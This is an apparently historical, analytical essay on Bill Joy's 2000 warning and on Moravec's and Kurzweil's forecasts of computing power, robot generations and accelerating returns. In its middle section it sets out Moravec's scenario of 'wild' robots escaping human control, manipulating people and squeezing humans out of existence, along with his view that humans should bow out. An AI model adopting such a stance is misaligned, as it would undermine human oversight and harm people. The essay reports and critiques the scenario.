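# Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the Kurzweil and Moravec forecasts behind it

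## Who Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec were, and the circles they moved in

In April 2000 the American technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. It warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could end the human species. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to two forecasters. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines during the twenty-first century, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to replace people altogether. On 1 April 2000 Joy debated both men at a symposium at Stanford University.

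The idea that robots might replace people is at least as old as the word "robot", which comes from a Czech play of 1921 in which the robots destroy their makers. By the 1990s the idea was also familiar among transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and the limits of the brain. Joy was not known as a transhumanist, which was part of what made his essay news. Markoff (2000), reporting on it for the *New York Times*, called him "an unlikely prophet" who was departing from his industry's optimism.

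Joy openly credited Kurzweil and Moravec, but it is unclear how much of his argument he borrowed, or from whom. The answer affects how much evidence his warning adds to theirs. An experienced engineer's agreement with earlier writers is fresh evidence if he worked out the danger from his own knowledge, but if he took his premises from them, it mostly repeats their evidence under a more famous name.

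### Three careers

Joy made his name as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, in the second half of the 1970s. He wrote a text editor called vi and a set of additions to the Unix operating system, and sent copies to other people with similar small computers. The collection grew into Berkeley Unix, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate. He took a job with Darpa, the US military's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the Internet, and in 1982 he joined the other founders of Sun. There he helped design the SPARC family of microprocessors and worked on the programming language Java.

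Joy's work was not in artificial intelligence. He wrote that in his Berkeley years he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near", and that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software and chips. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and thought they were still nowhere near reliable enough. That work gave him first-hand knowledge of how complicated systems fail, but no special knowledge of robots, genes or molecules, and he said he entered the subject as a generalist.

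Kurzweil built machines that recognise patterns. He took a computer science degree at MIT, started several companies, and in 1976 brought out a reading machine for the blind, which scanned a printed page, recognised the letters and spoke the words aloud. *Fortune* also credits him with the flatbed scanner and with large-vocabulary speech-recognition software. Musicians knew him for his electronic keyboards. Edge's *The Singularity*, a page about his later ideas, lists among his honours the Grace Murray Hopper Award of the Association for Computing Machinery, which Joy also won, and the 1994 Dickson Prize, Carnegie Mellon University's top science prize. The computing establishment had therefore honoured Kurzweil well before he published his best-known forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at the end of 1998.

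Moravec was the only one of the three men whose daily job was making robots work. He ran the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he worked on how a robot can know where it is when its sensors are noisy. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*, describes the laboratory's solution. The program divides the robot's surroundings into a grid of cells. Each sensor reading adds a little evidence that a given cell is empty or occupied, and over thousands of readings the errors tend to cancel. The laboratory devised this method in the 1980s for two-dimensional maps, and in 1992 it cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold. Moravec also wrote two books about the long-term future of robots, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998).

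### Computing power, and what machines could do with it

Both forecasters relied on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. People soon extended the observation to computing power in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, gives the usual loose version in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), where computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years.

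Forecasts of computer power are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. After *n* doublings a computer is 2ⁿ times as powerful, so twenty doublings make it about a million times as powerful. That takes forty years if each doubling takes two years, thirty years at eighteen months, and twenty at one year. Moravec thought the doubling time for computer power at a given price had fallen from two years before the 1980s to eighteen months during the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. Moore's law describes what the industry has achieved, and no law of physics guarantees the next doubling.

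Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Through the 1970s and 1980s, robotics researchers typically had computers of about 1 MIPS. The figure passed 10 and then 100 in the 1990s, and by 1999 the fastest desktop computers reached 1,000. Apple's $1,600 iBook laptop exceeded 500. MIPS measure only speed, not how well programs use it.

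The most famous machine of the period was IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million chess positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Roads and corridors were harder for machines because they lack the exact rules and predictable board of chess, and the record there was mixed. In October 1995 Navlab V, a minivan that Carnegie Mellon's roboticists had converted, crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego. It steered itself more than 95 percent of the time, while researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake. Its computer was a 25-MIPS laptop with a microprocessor from Sun, Joy's company.

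The best research robots of the mid-1990s could map office hallways and find their way around them for days before getting lost. But Moravec put the commercial standard at six months without a serious mistake, and reported that buyers sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide. Most of the factory vehicles among them followed signal wires under the floor, a technique from the 1960s, and the companies that had built the robots were struggling or gone. Moravec compared the computers of 1999 to the nervous system of an insect.

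In 1998 the case for worry rested on where the doublings in computing power would lead and on technologies that nobody had yet built, so a sensible engineer could look at the robots of the day and see nothing to fear.

### Assemblers and uploads

The first of these was molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler set out in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed building things atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. His central device, the assembler, would put molecules into place one after another and could build almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler. The number of assemblers could then keep doubling, so one working device would in principle be enough to start an industry. Drexler's hopes and fears both came from this self-copying, which would make goods very cheap but might also be impossible to stop. The Foresight Institute's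 *1989*, a retrospective on a conference held that year, recalls that Drexler presented an assembler design there that would hold its parts in position to within about 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom, but nobody had built one by 1998.

The second was mind uploading, copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Writers of the 1990s, Joy among them, often called it downloading. In Bostrom's account, a machine first scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by photographing thin slices of the tissue under a microscope or by sending in molecular machines to take the brain apart. Software then reconstructs the network of nerve cells from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of cell behaves, and a powerful computer runs the whole network. If this worked, the result would have the original person's memories and personality, and could live in a robot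 body or a simulated world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether it would be the same person or only a copy that believed it was.

Uploading needs far more computing power than anyone had in the 1990s, and it might need molecular machines to scan the brain. People who trusted both Moore's law and Drexler's chemistry therefore had some reason to expect uploading, and much more than people who doubted either.

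### The organisations

People who took these prospects seriously had begun to organise in the mid-1980s. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology and make its arrival safer. According to the institute's programme, *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, Stanford's computer science department hosted the meeting in October 1989 and the chemical company DuPont helped fund it. The speakers came from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs and Yale as well as from Drexler's own circle. Most of the last day was about nanotechnology's consequences, with talks on risk assessment, economics and an environmentalist's hopes and fears.

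The Extropians were different: mostly American, younger and noisier. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who later changed his name to Max More, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Morrow. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. They later founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom, or 1990 according to Munk Debates' *Max More*. The institute's email list did more than its conferences to spread the ideas, and Bostrom, who knew the scene as an insider, says that many people first encountered transhumanism through the list in the mid-1990s.

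Members expected to live much longer than their parents, perhaps indefinitely, and to improve their minds and bodies. In a cover story in The Observer (1995), More looked forward to brain implants and robot bodies. He had already signed up for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Members were libertarian and impatient with critics. In its introduction to the 1997 conference, on its *Conferences & Summits* page, the Extropy Institute rejected the idea that "fear of progress and technology" could improve the future. In *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait, the AI researcher Goertzel (2000) described people who wanted to push every kind of technology ahead as fast as possible.

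Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly in reaction to this style. They wanted a more respectable organization that was open to transhumanists of any politics. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, Bostrom (1998) said the association aimed to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline, and promised to make the public aware of the risks of the new technologies as well as the benefits.

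The groups' memberships overlapped. Drexler gave the keynote speech at the Extropians' 1997 conference, where Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, also spoke, three years before the magazine printed Joy's warning. At the Extropians' 1999 meeting, Peterson spoke for Foresight on a panel of reports from transhumanist organisations, alongside More and Bostrom.

### Who had ties to whom

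Joy's documented tie before 2000 is to Drexler and Foresight. He read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and spoke at Foresight's 1989 conference as Sun's vice president for research and development. DuPont and Bell Labs also sent speakers, so appearing there does not make anyone a transhumanist, but it does show that Drexler's ideas had reached Joy about nine years before he met Kurzweil. He appears on none of the Extropy Institute's conference programmes from 1994 to 2001, though the introduction to the 2001 conference mentions him as an opponent.

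Kurzweil, whose conversation set Joy worrying, has no documented tie of this kind before 2000. The Extropians' programmes first list him in June 2001, as keynote speaker. Speakers' lists are weak evidence, since they don't record whom he wrote to or what he read, and 2001 may not have been his first contact. An undated report in Reason places him at a nanotechnology conference some time after Joy's essay. The Extropians' own messages are better evidence. When his book came out, Finney (1998), in *Immortality at last Ray Kurzweil's new book is a real stunner*, told the list that it sounded very similar to Moravec and that it was amazing to see such ideas "beginning to enter the mainstream". Two months later Linksvayer (1999) heard Kurzweil speak at a San Francisco bookshop and reported "the usual stuff", meaning superintelligence, uploading and nanotechnology. Another list member in the audience,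 Damien Sullivan (1999), writing as phoenix in *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, admitted to knowing nothing about Kurzweil's earlier book and thought some of the people near him were amused and disbelieving. Kurzweil was an outsider to these listeners, though they already knew the ideas.

By then, readers who had never heard of the Extropians could also come across these ideas. Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, reviewed Kurzweil's and Moravec's new books together in *Nature*. Viking had published one and Oxford University Press the other.

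Of the three, Moravec had the clearest ties to the transhumanists. He gave the keynote speech, "The Age of Robots", at the first Extropian conference in 1994. *Extropy* magazine ran two pieces by him, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, and the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* carried one of his papers, which Bostrom (1998) announced to the list in *Announcement: Moravec paper*. He clearly had some influence on them, since the second issue of *Extropy* reviewed *Mind Children*, which he had written before the Extropy Institute existed.

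## Moravec's forecast of robots that outcompete people, 1974–1999

Moravec's forecast grew out of a disagreement with his doctoral supervisor, John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and lacked only the right programs. Moravec, a student at the laboratory in the 1970s, was trying to make a robot see, and the laboratory's computer was far too slow. Each camera image had about a million points. As Moravec recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), the computer took seconds to touch every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human sight does far more every tenth of a second.

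Moravec tried to quantify the shortfall, first in 1974 and then at length in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He treated each neuron as a switch that can flip once a millisecond. Forty billion neurons would then make 40 trillion flips a second, which he put at roughly a million times the best the laboratory's PDP-10 computer could do. The PDP-10 ran at a little under 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), so by this estimate the brain performed about a trillion (10¹²) instructions a second. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, so by 1986 it would buy the equivalent of a million of them, enough to match a person.

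McCarthy replied with a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He agreed that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the millionfold increase, but he doubted that the field's current ideas would be enough even on machines a billion times faster. He also pointed out that a slow computer can still run a good program slowly. By Moravec's figures, doing everything human vision does to one picture would take the PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force method existed, somebody should therefore be able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

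The partial answer in Moravec's essay is that researchers find good programs by trying out many bad ones, and they can't try many if each takes two days. Fast hardware therefore helps them find the right software, but this doesn't show how long the search will take. Every later version of the forecast has the same gap.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec redid the calculation for *Mind Children* in the mid-1980s and revised it again for *Robot*. He gave the fullest short version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The paper starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood the retina better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and robot vision programs did a similar job, so Moravec could compare the tissue directly with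 software.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about one small patch of the image, marking an edge between light and dark or a movement. The retina does this about ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own work that an efficient program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina is therefore worth

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

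The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The second ratio is rough. In *Scientific American*, Moravec counted only the layer of the retina that processes images, about 0.02 gram of tissue, and found the brain to be 75,000 times heavier. He rounded the resulting estimate of the brain's computing power to the same 100 million MIPS.

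The total comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for less demanding programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish and be written as efficiently as good vision software. Nobody had such programs for language or planning, so his figure is the computing power needed to match a brain if engineers already knew how to write the software well.

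One of Moravec's two cross-checks used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers that people found pleasant to use had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and that ratio again puts the brain at 100 million MIPS. However, the one-byte figure is a guess, and the ratio comes from what people wanted in a personal computer.

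The other check used Deep Blue. A chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's special chips matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played at nearly the same strength, Kasparov would have to apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible for perhaps the best player ever. But nobody had measured the fraction independently, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. Because Kasparov can't have used more than his whole brain, the check counts mainly against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS.

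### How the estimate and the dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) Moravec gave his own account of how his numbers had changed.

| Period | How he estimated the brain | Operations a second | When a machine would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching in the brain, compared with switching in circuits | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a programme on the scale of Apollo |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
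| *Robot* (1999) | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, for $1,000 |

The last tenfold rise came from comparing the brain and retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal neurons, so the brain is a larger multiple of the retina by volume than by cell count.

The higher estimates explain only part of the delay. A hundredfold increase needs fewer than seven extra doublings, or about thirteen years at the old two-year pace, but the date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. The rest of the delay was mostly due to a lack of funding. By the end of the 1970s Moravec saw that nobody would pay for an Apollo programme in AI, so he forecast a supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would give AI researchers even a supercomputer, and he began to wait for the power to become cheap. Between 1988 and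 1999 he made his target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the power at a tenth of the price, but the date hardly moved because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to have enough power within a decade. He thought their owners would keep them for scientific problems, since a machine costing tens of millions of dollars would be a poor substitute for one employee. He expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach that power in the 2020s, a cautious date given his own data. Going from about 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would reach that level around 2016 if power doubled every year, the pace he reported for the 1990s, around 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and around 2033 if it doubled every two years.

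Moravec expected a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and thought robots would surpass people well before 2050. That put the finished robot ten to twenty years after the cheap hardware, though he did not always distinguish between the two. For example, he told a reader who wanted a crash programme that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

After forty years of disappointment, many veteran AI researchers thought centuries more likely than decades. Moravec blamed the disappointment on a shortage of computing power, which he thought was already ending. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter of *Robot*, he wrote that AI laboratories used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Because budgets fell along with computer prices, each program still ran at about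 1 MIPS. After 1990 the machines could hardly get cheaper and became faster instead, and within a few years computers were reading text, recognising speech and steering cars.

### What the journal's commentators objected to

The *Journal of Transhumanism* published comments on the paper, and Moravec answered them in March and April 1998. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, but he questioned the evidence. Moravec had relied on chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because progress in them seemed to depend on processing power, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If these researchers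 were right, Moravec's examples showed that faster computers help in fields limited by processing power, but gave no reason to expect the same in other fields.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and the other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. Most human cleverness is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he would then agree that the knowledge might not accumulate as fast as the hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but held that under current conditions computing power set the pace. He was counting on a commercial robot industry to supply the data and the trial and error, and hoped it would start growing soon and eventually become much bigger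 than the information industry of the day. His brain estimate does not support this forecast, which is about markets.

Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which a standard computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, reaching 100 × 2ⁿ MIPS after *n* years. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase. Since 2²⁰ is a little over a million, AI arrives in year 20 if there are 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same.

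Moravec then estimated how soon the hardware would be ready if the field replaced researchers with computing power. If it fired half its researchers and doubled the power of the remaining computers, the hardware would be ready in year 19. With 125 researchers and eight times the power each, it would be ready in year 17. Ten researchers with machines costing $10 million a year would have enough power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many advances depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

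Hanson called this the start of a model. It did not specify how many trials the work needs, or how quickly a given number of researchers could run them on given machines. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers that day. In the model, the software is also ready whenever the hardware is, which was the point in dispute. The model does show why Moravec could be relaxed about errors in his brain estimate. As long as computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years.

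Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, called the estimates "fairly robust" but objected to using the retina as a yardstick. The retina is flat, uniform and highly optimised, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same volume. Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is below Moravec's figure. Moravec himself had reached the top of that range in 1988 using neuron counts.

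Sandberg's other calculation gave a figure a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS.

Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He admitted that the retina might be misleading. It has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, which would make his figure for the brain too high. But the rest of the brain is free of that constraint and may have evolved better designs, which would make the figure too low. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals, arguing that only the final result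 of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". His own 1976 estimate had counted the flips of neurons in much the same way.

The retina method did help Moravec answer another commentator, Paul Hughes, who argued that structures inside each neuron might raise the computing requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec had based his estimate on what the whole retina does, so it already included the work of any such structures there.

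Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, returned to the question of software. The Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and in his view little had come of it. He argued that speed was necessary, but so was the right structure. Moravec pointed to the robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s and now drove across the country. This is good evidence that computing power matters, but Duch had already accepted that it was necessary.

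### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected engineers to build robot minds in roughly the order in which animal minds evolved. In his 1999 article, he described four generations of "universal" robots, general-purpose machines that could run programs for many different jobs. He dated the first generation to 2010 and the last to 2040, and in the preface to *Robot* he allowed a decade for each.

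| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS | New ability | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Moves around and does simple chores under fixed programs | 2010 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure | 2020 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses actions in a simulation of the world | 2030 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Reasons and generalises | 2040 |

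Moravec's essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) illustrates the differences between the generations with household examples. If part of a kitchen is too cramped for a first-generation robot to finish a job, the robot keeps failing until somebody changes the kitchen or the program. A second-generation robot makes several false starts but probably finds its own way round the problem. Software modules reward it for working quickly and punish it for breaking things, so its habits improve. A third-generation robot practises in a simulation first and probably succeeds at the first real attempt. If a fourth-generation robot is told that the water is running in the bath, it works out that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. People could also give it very general goals, such as "make a smarter robot".

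The equal ten-year steps come from computing power. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS takes about 14 doublings, so the schedule needs a doubling roughly every two years, half the pace Moravec was reporting for the 1990s. By his figures, evolution's steps grew shorter. Our ancestors took 300 million years to get from something insect-like to something lizard-like, then 150 million to reach the mouse stage, 70 million to reach the monkey and 50 million to reach the human. If engineers were retracing evolution, their first step might also be the slowest. Moravec suspected something similar, and wrote that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

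Moravec had already been wrong once about the short term. In 1988 he had hoped that the small companies then selling cleaning and security robots would go on to make free-roaming machines, but few customers bought their robots. He was now planning his own business to fit factory vehicles with better navigation by about 2000. He expected small home vacuum cleaners to follow by 2005 and the first universal robots by 2010, with each product paying for the research behind the next.

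### How robots would displace people

Moravec expected fourth-generation robots to outdo people at every kind of work. He described what might follow in a passage of *Robot* that Joy later quoted. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors, and gave South America as an example. It was once an island full of marsupials, mammals that carry their young in pouches. When the Panama isthmus rose and joined it to North America, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems came south. Within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials.

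Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would displace people without needing to attack anyone. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could pay. Unable to afford food or somewhere to live, humans would be "squeezed out of existence".

Moravec immediately added that real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and they could use the proceeds of robot labour to keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". In his 1993 essay, voters would tax the automated companies and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Robots would not get the vote. Engineers would build the law into the companies' controlling software, much like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that a company would have no desire to cheat. The lawful companies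 would jointly suppress any that went wrong. Moravec compared everyday life under this arrangement to life in the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did most of the labour and most citizens seemed content.

Moravec also saw limits to this protection. A community that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away. Companies competing for customers would understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. In space they would meet former companies that no longer answered to human voters, and anyone who fell behind there would probably be absorbed by a neighbour.

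The mathematician James Case thought the loss of jobs was the most convincing part of *Robot*. In *Progress in Robotics*, Case (2000) agreed that most workers might become unemployable at any wage within Moravec's forty years, but he disagreed about which jobs would go first. Moravec pictured robots taking the least skilled jobs first and pushing people into more skilled work, while Case thought computers were already removing jobs in the middle, among managers and skilled production workers.

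Moravec needed further assumptions to get from people losing their jobs to people losing the means to live. He assumed that robot industries would spend their earnings on their own growth. But a machine that works for its owner does not bid for land on its own behalf. The 1999 article predicts companies with no human employees or investors, whereas in the 1993 essay human shareholders still draw profits after complete automation.

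People start out owning nearly all the land and minerals that the robots would want, so rising prices would make those owners richer. The squeeze would fall first on people who live on wages and own little, and would reach the owners only if they sold or otherwise lost their property. The argument also depends on robots wanting the same scarce things that people need. Moravec expected much of industry to move into space for cheap energy and room, which would reduce competition for them on Earth.

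The comparison with marsupials adds little here, because the marsupials owned nothing and could not pass laws. The protection Moravec described for people depends on their owning property and passing laws, and it lasts only while voters can control companies much cleverer than themselves. The danger is smaller if he was wrong about robots owning companies, but people could lose their protection much sooner than he expected if he was wrong about laws built into software.

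### Why Moravec welcomed it

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his own publicity for the book, Moravec wrote that robots would displace people from essential roles and, "rather quickly", could displace them from existence. He was less alarmed than many because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, "mind children" built in our image. Since parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better, he thought people should give the robots every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He had held this view for at least a decade, having written in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would carry on human culture without the genes that built us, and that our DNA would then be "out of a job".

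He also thought that intelligent machines were inevitable in the near term, barring a cataclysm, because each advance would benefit its makers and users. If nobody could stop the process, people could only arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves. "Tame" machines would look after them for a while, as grown children sometimes look after elderly parents, but the future would belong to "wild" machines beyond human control. The Futurist (1999) reported that he could imagine people ending up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

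This was a judgement about what is worth preserving. Moravec thought it was enough for minds and culture to continue, in whatever bodies, and that some people could join their successors by becoming machines. Someone who cared about the survival of human beings as such could accept all his calculations and still regard that future as a catastrophe.

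## Kurzweil's forecast of machines that match and absorb human minds, 1990–1999

Moravec thought that some people might join their mechanical successors by becoming machines, but Kurzweil expected most people to do so gradually, because they liked the results. He forecast that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020, and that by 2099 people and computers would no longer be clearly distinguishable.

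Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled that he had found it difficult to see beyond that point. The book also forecast a worldwide information network, which helped his reputation once the web arrived. In 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* cited that forecast as a reason to take him very seriously, but gave his figure for the brain's speed a million times too low. By then Kurzweil had published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made dated forecasts for the next century and offered a theory to support them.

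### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil theorized that an evolutionary process speeds up because it builds on its own products. Life took billions of years to produce the first cells. Once DNA provided a reliable record of what had worked, the gaps between major steps shrank to hundreds of millions of years, then tens of millions, then less. Technology continues the process, because people record their inventions and use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the 1990s they were designing new ones on workstations that worked out many of the details.

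Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is that as order increases exponentially, "the time interval between salient events grows shorter as time passes". He defined order as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for living things.

In this general form the law is hard to test. Kurzweil gave no unit for order, and somebody has to decide which events count as salient. People remember recent inventions better than old ones, so almost any list will seem to show events coming faster.

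Kurzweil plotted 49 computing machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He used a scale on which each step up is a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth would make a straight line. His points fell close to a straight line but curved slightly upwards, because growth was speeding up. By his estimate, the number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s.

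These machines used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to fail by 2020, when parts of a transistor would be just a few atoms thick, but he expected another technology to take over "without missing a beat". The nearest candidate was a chip with many layers of circuitry instead of one. Beyond that, he listed circuits made from carbon nanotubes, which are molecule-sized tubes, and computers that use light, DNA or quantum effects.

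Exponential growth usually stops. Kurzweil himself gave the example of rabbits that reach a new country and multiply until they run out of food or meet a predator. He argued that the evolution of technology is different because it draws on two things that never run out: the order it has already built up, and the disorder around it, which supplies new options. But chip makers also need money, energy and a manufacturing process that works. Computing had changed technologies four times in a century without ending the trend, which is better support for his forecast. Four is a small number, though, and in 1999 none of the proposed successors could compete with ordinary chips.

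Kurzweil listed himself, Moravec and the computer scientist David Waltz among the people who noticed in the 1980s that this growth began long before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil and Moravec were therefore extending the same trend, so their agreement about future hardware adds little evidence that they were right.

### From exponential to double exponential growth

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil turned the theory into a short mathematical model with four quantities:

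- *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given price.
- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *N* is the amount people spend on computation.
- *t* is time.

*C*₁ and *C*₂ below are constants. Kurzweil first assumed that computers improve in proportion to knowledge:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

He also assumed that better computers help people to learn faster, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

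d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*

Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is what exponential growth means. If *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp(*C*₁*C*₂*t*)

Since *V* is proportional to *W*, computing power grows in the same way and doubles at fixed intervals, as in Moore's law.

To get the doubling time to shrink, Kurzweil added spending. More powerful computers attract more money, and more money buys more computation with which to design the next generation:

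d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*NV* = (*C*₁*C*₂*N*) × *W*

The growth rate is now *C*₁*C*₂*N*, so it rises whenever *N* does. Suppose that spending starts at *N*₀ and itself grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that *N* = *N*₀ exp(*gt*). Then

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*C*₁*C*₂*N*₀/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. It follows from the assumption that spending grows. If *N* stays constant, the model returns to a fixed doubling time.

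The 2001 essay contains a slip in the last step. The formula Kurzweil printed reduces to an exponential of *t*², which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. He derived a double exponential from the same assumptions in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to a later book.

Kurzweil's data do not support spending as the explanation. In the curve he fitted to the twentieth century, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years, which shortens the doubling time from about four years to a little over one. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending would also have risen only 3.4-fold, or little more than 1 percent a year. The 2005 appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year, which would mean that the world spent nearly $300 billion on mechanical calculators and punched-card machines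 in 1900. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, and it must have affected the pace of progress much less than the model implies.

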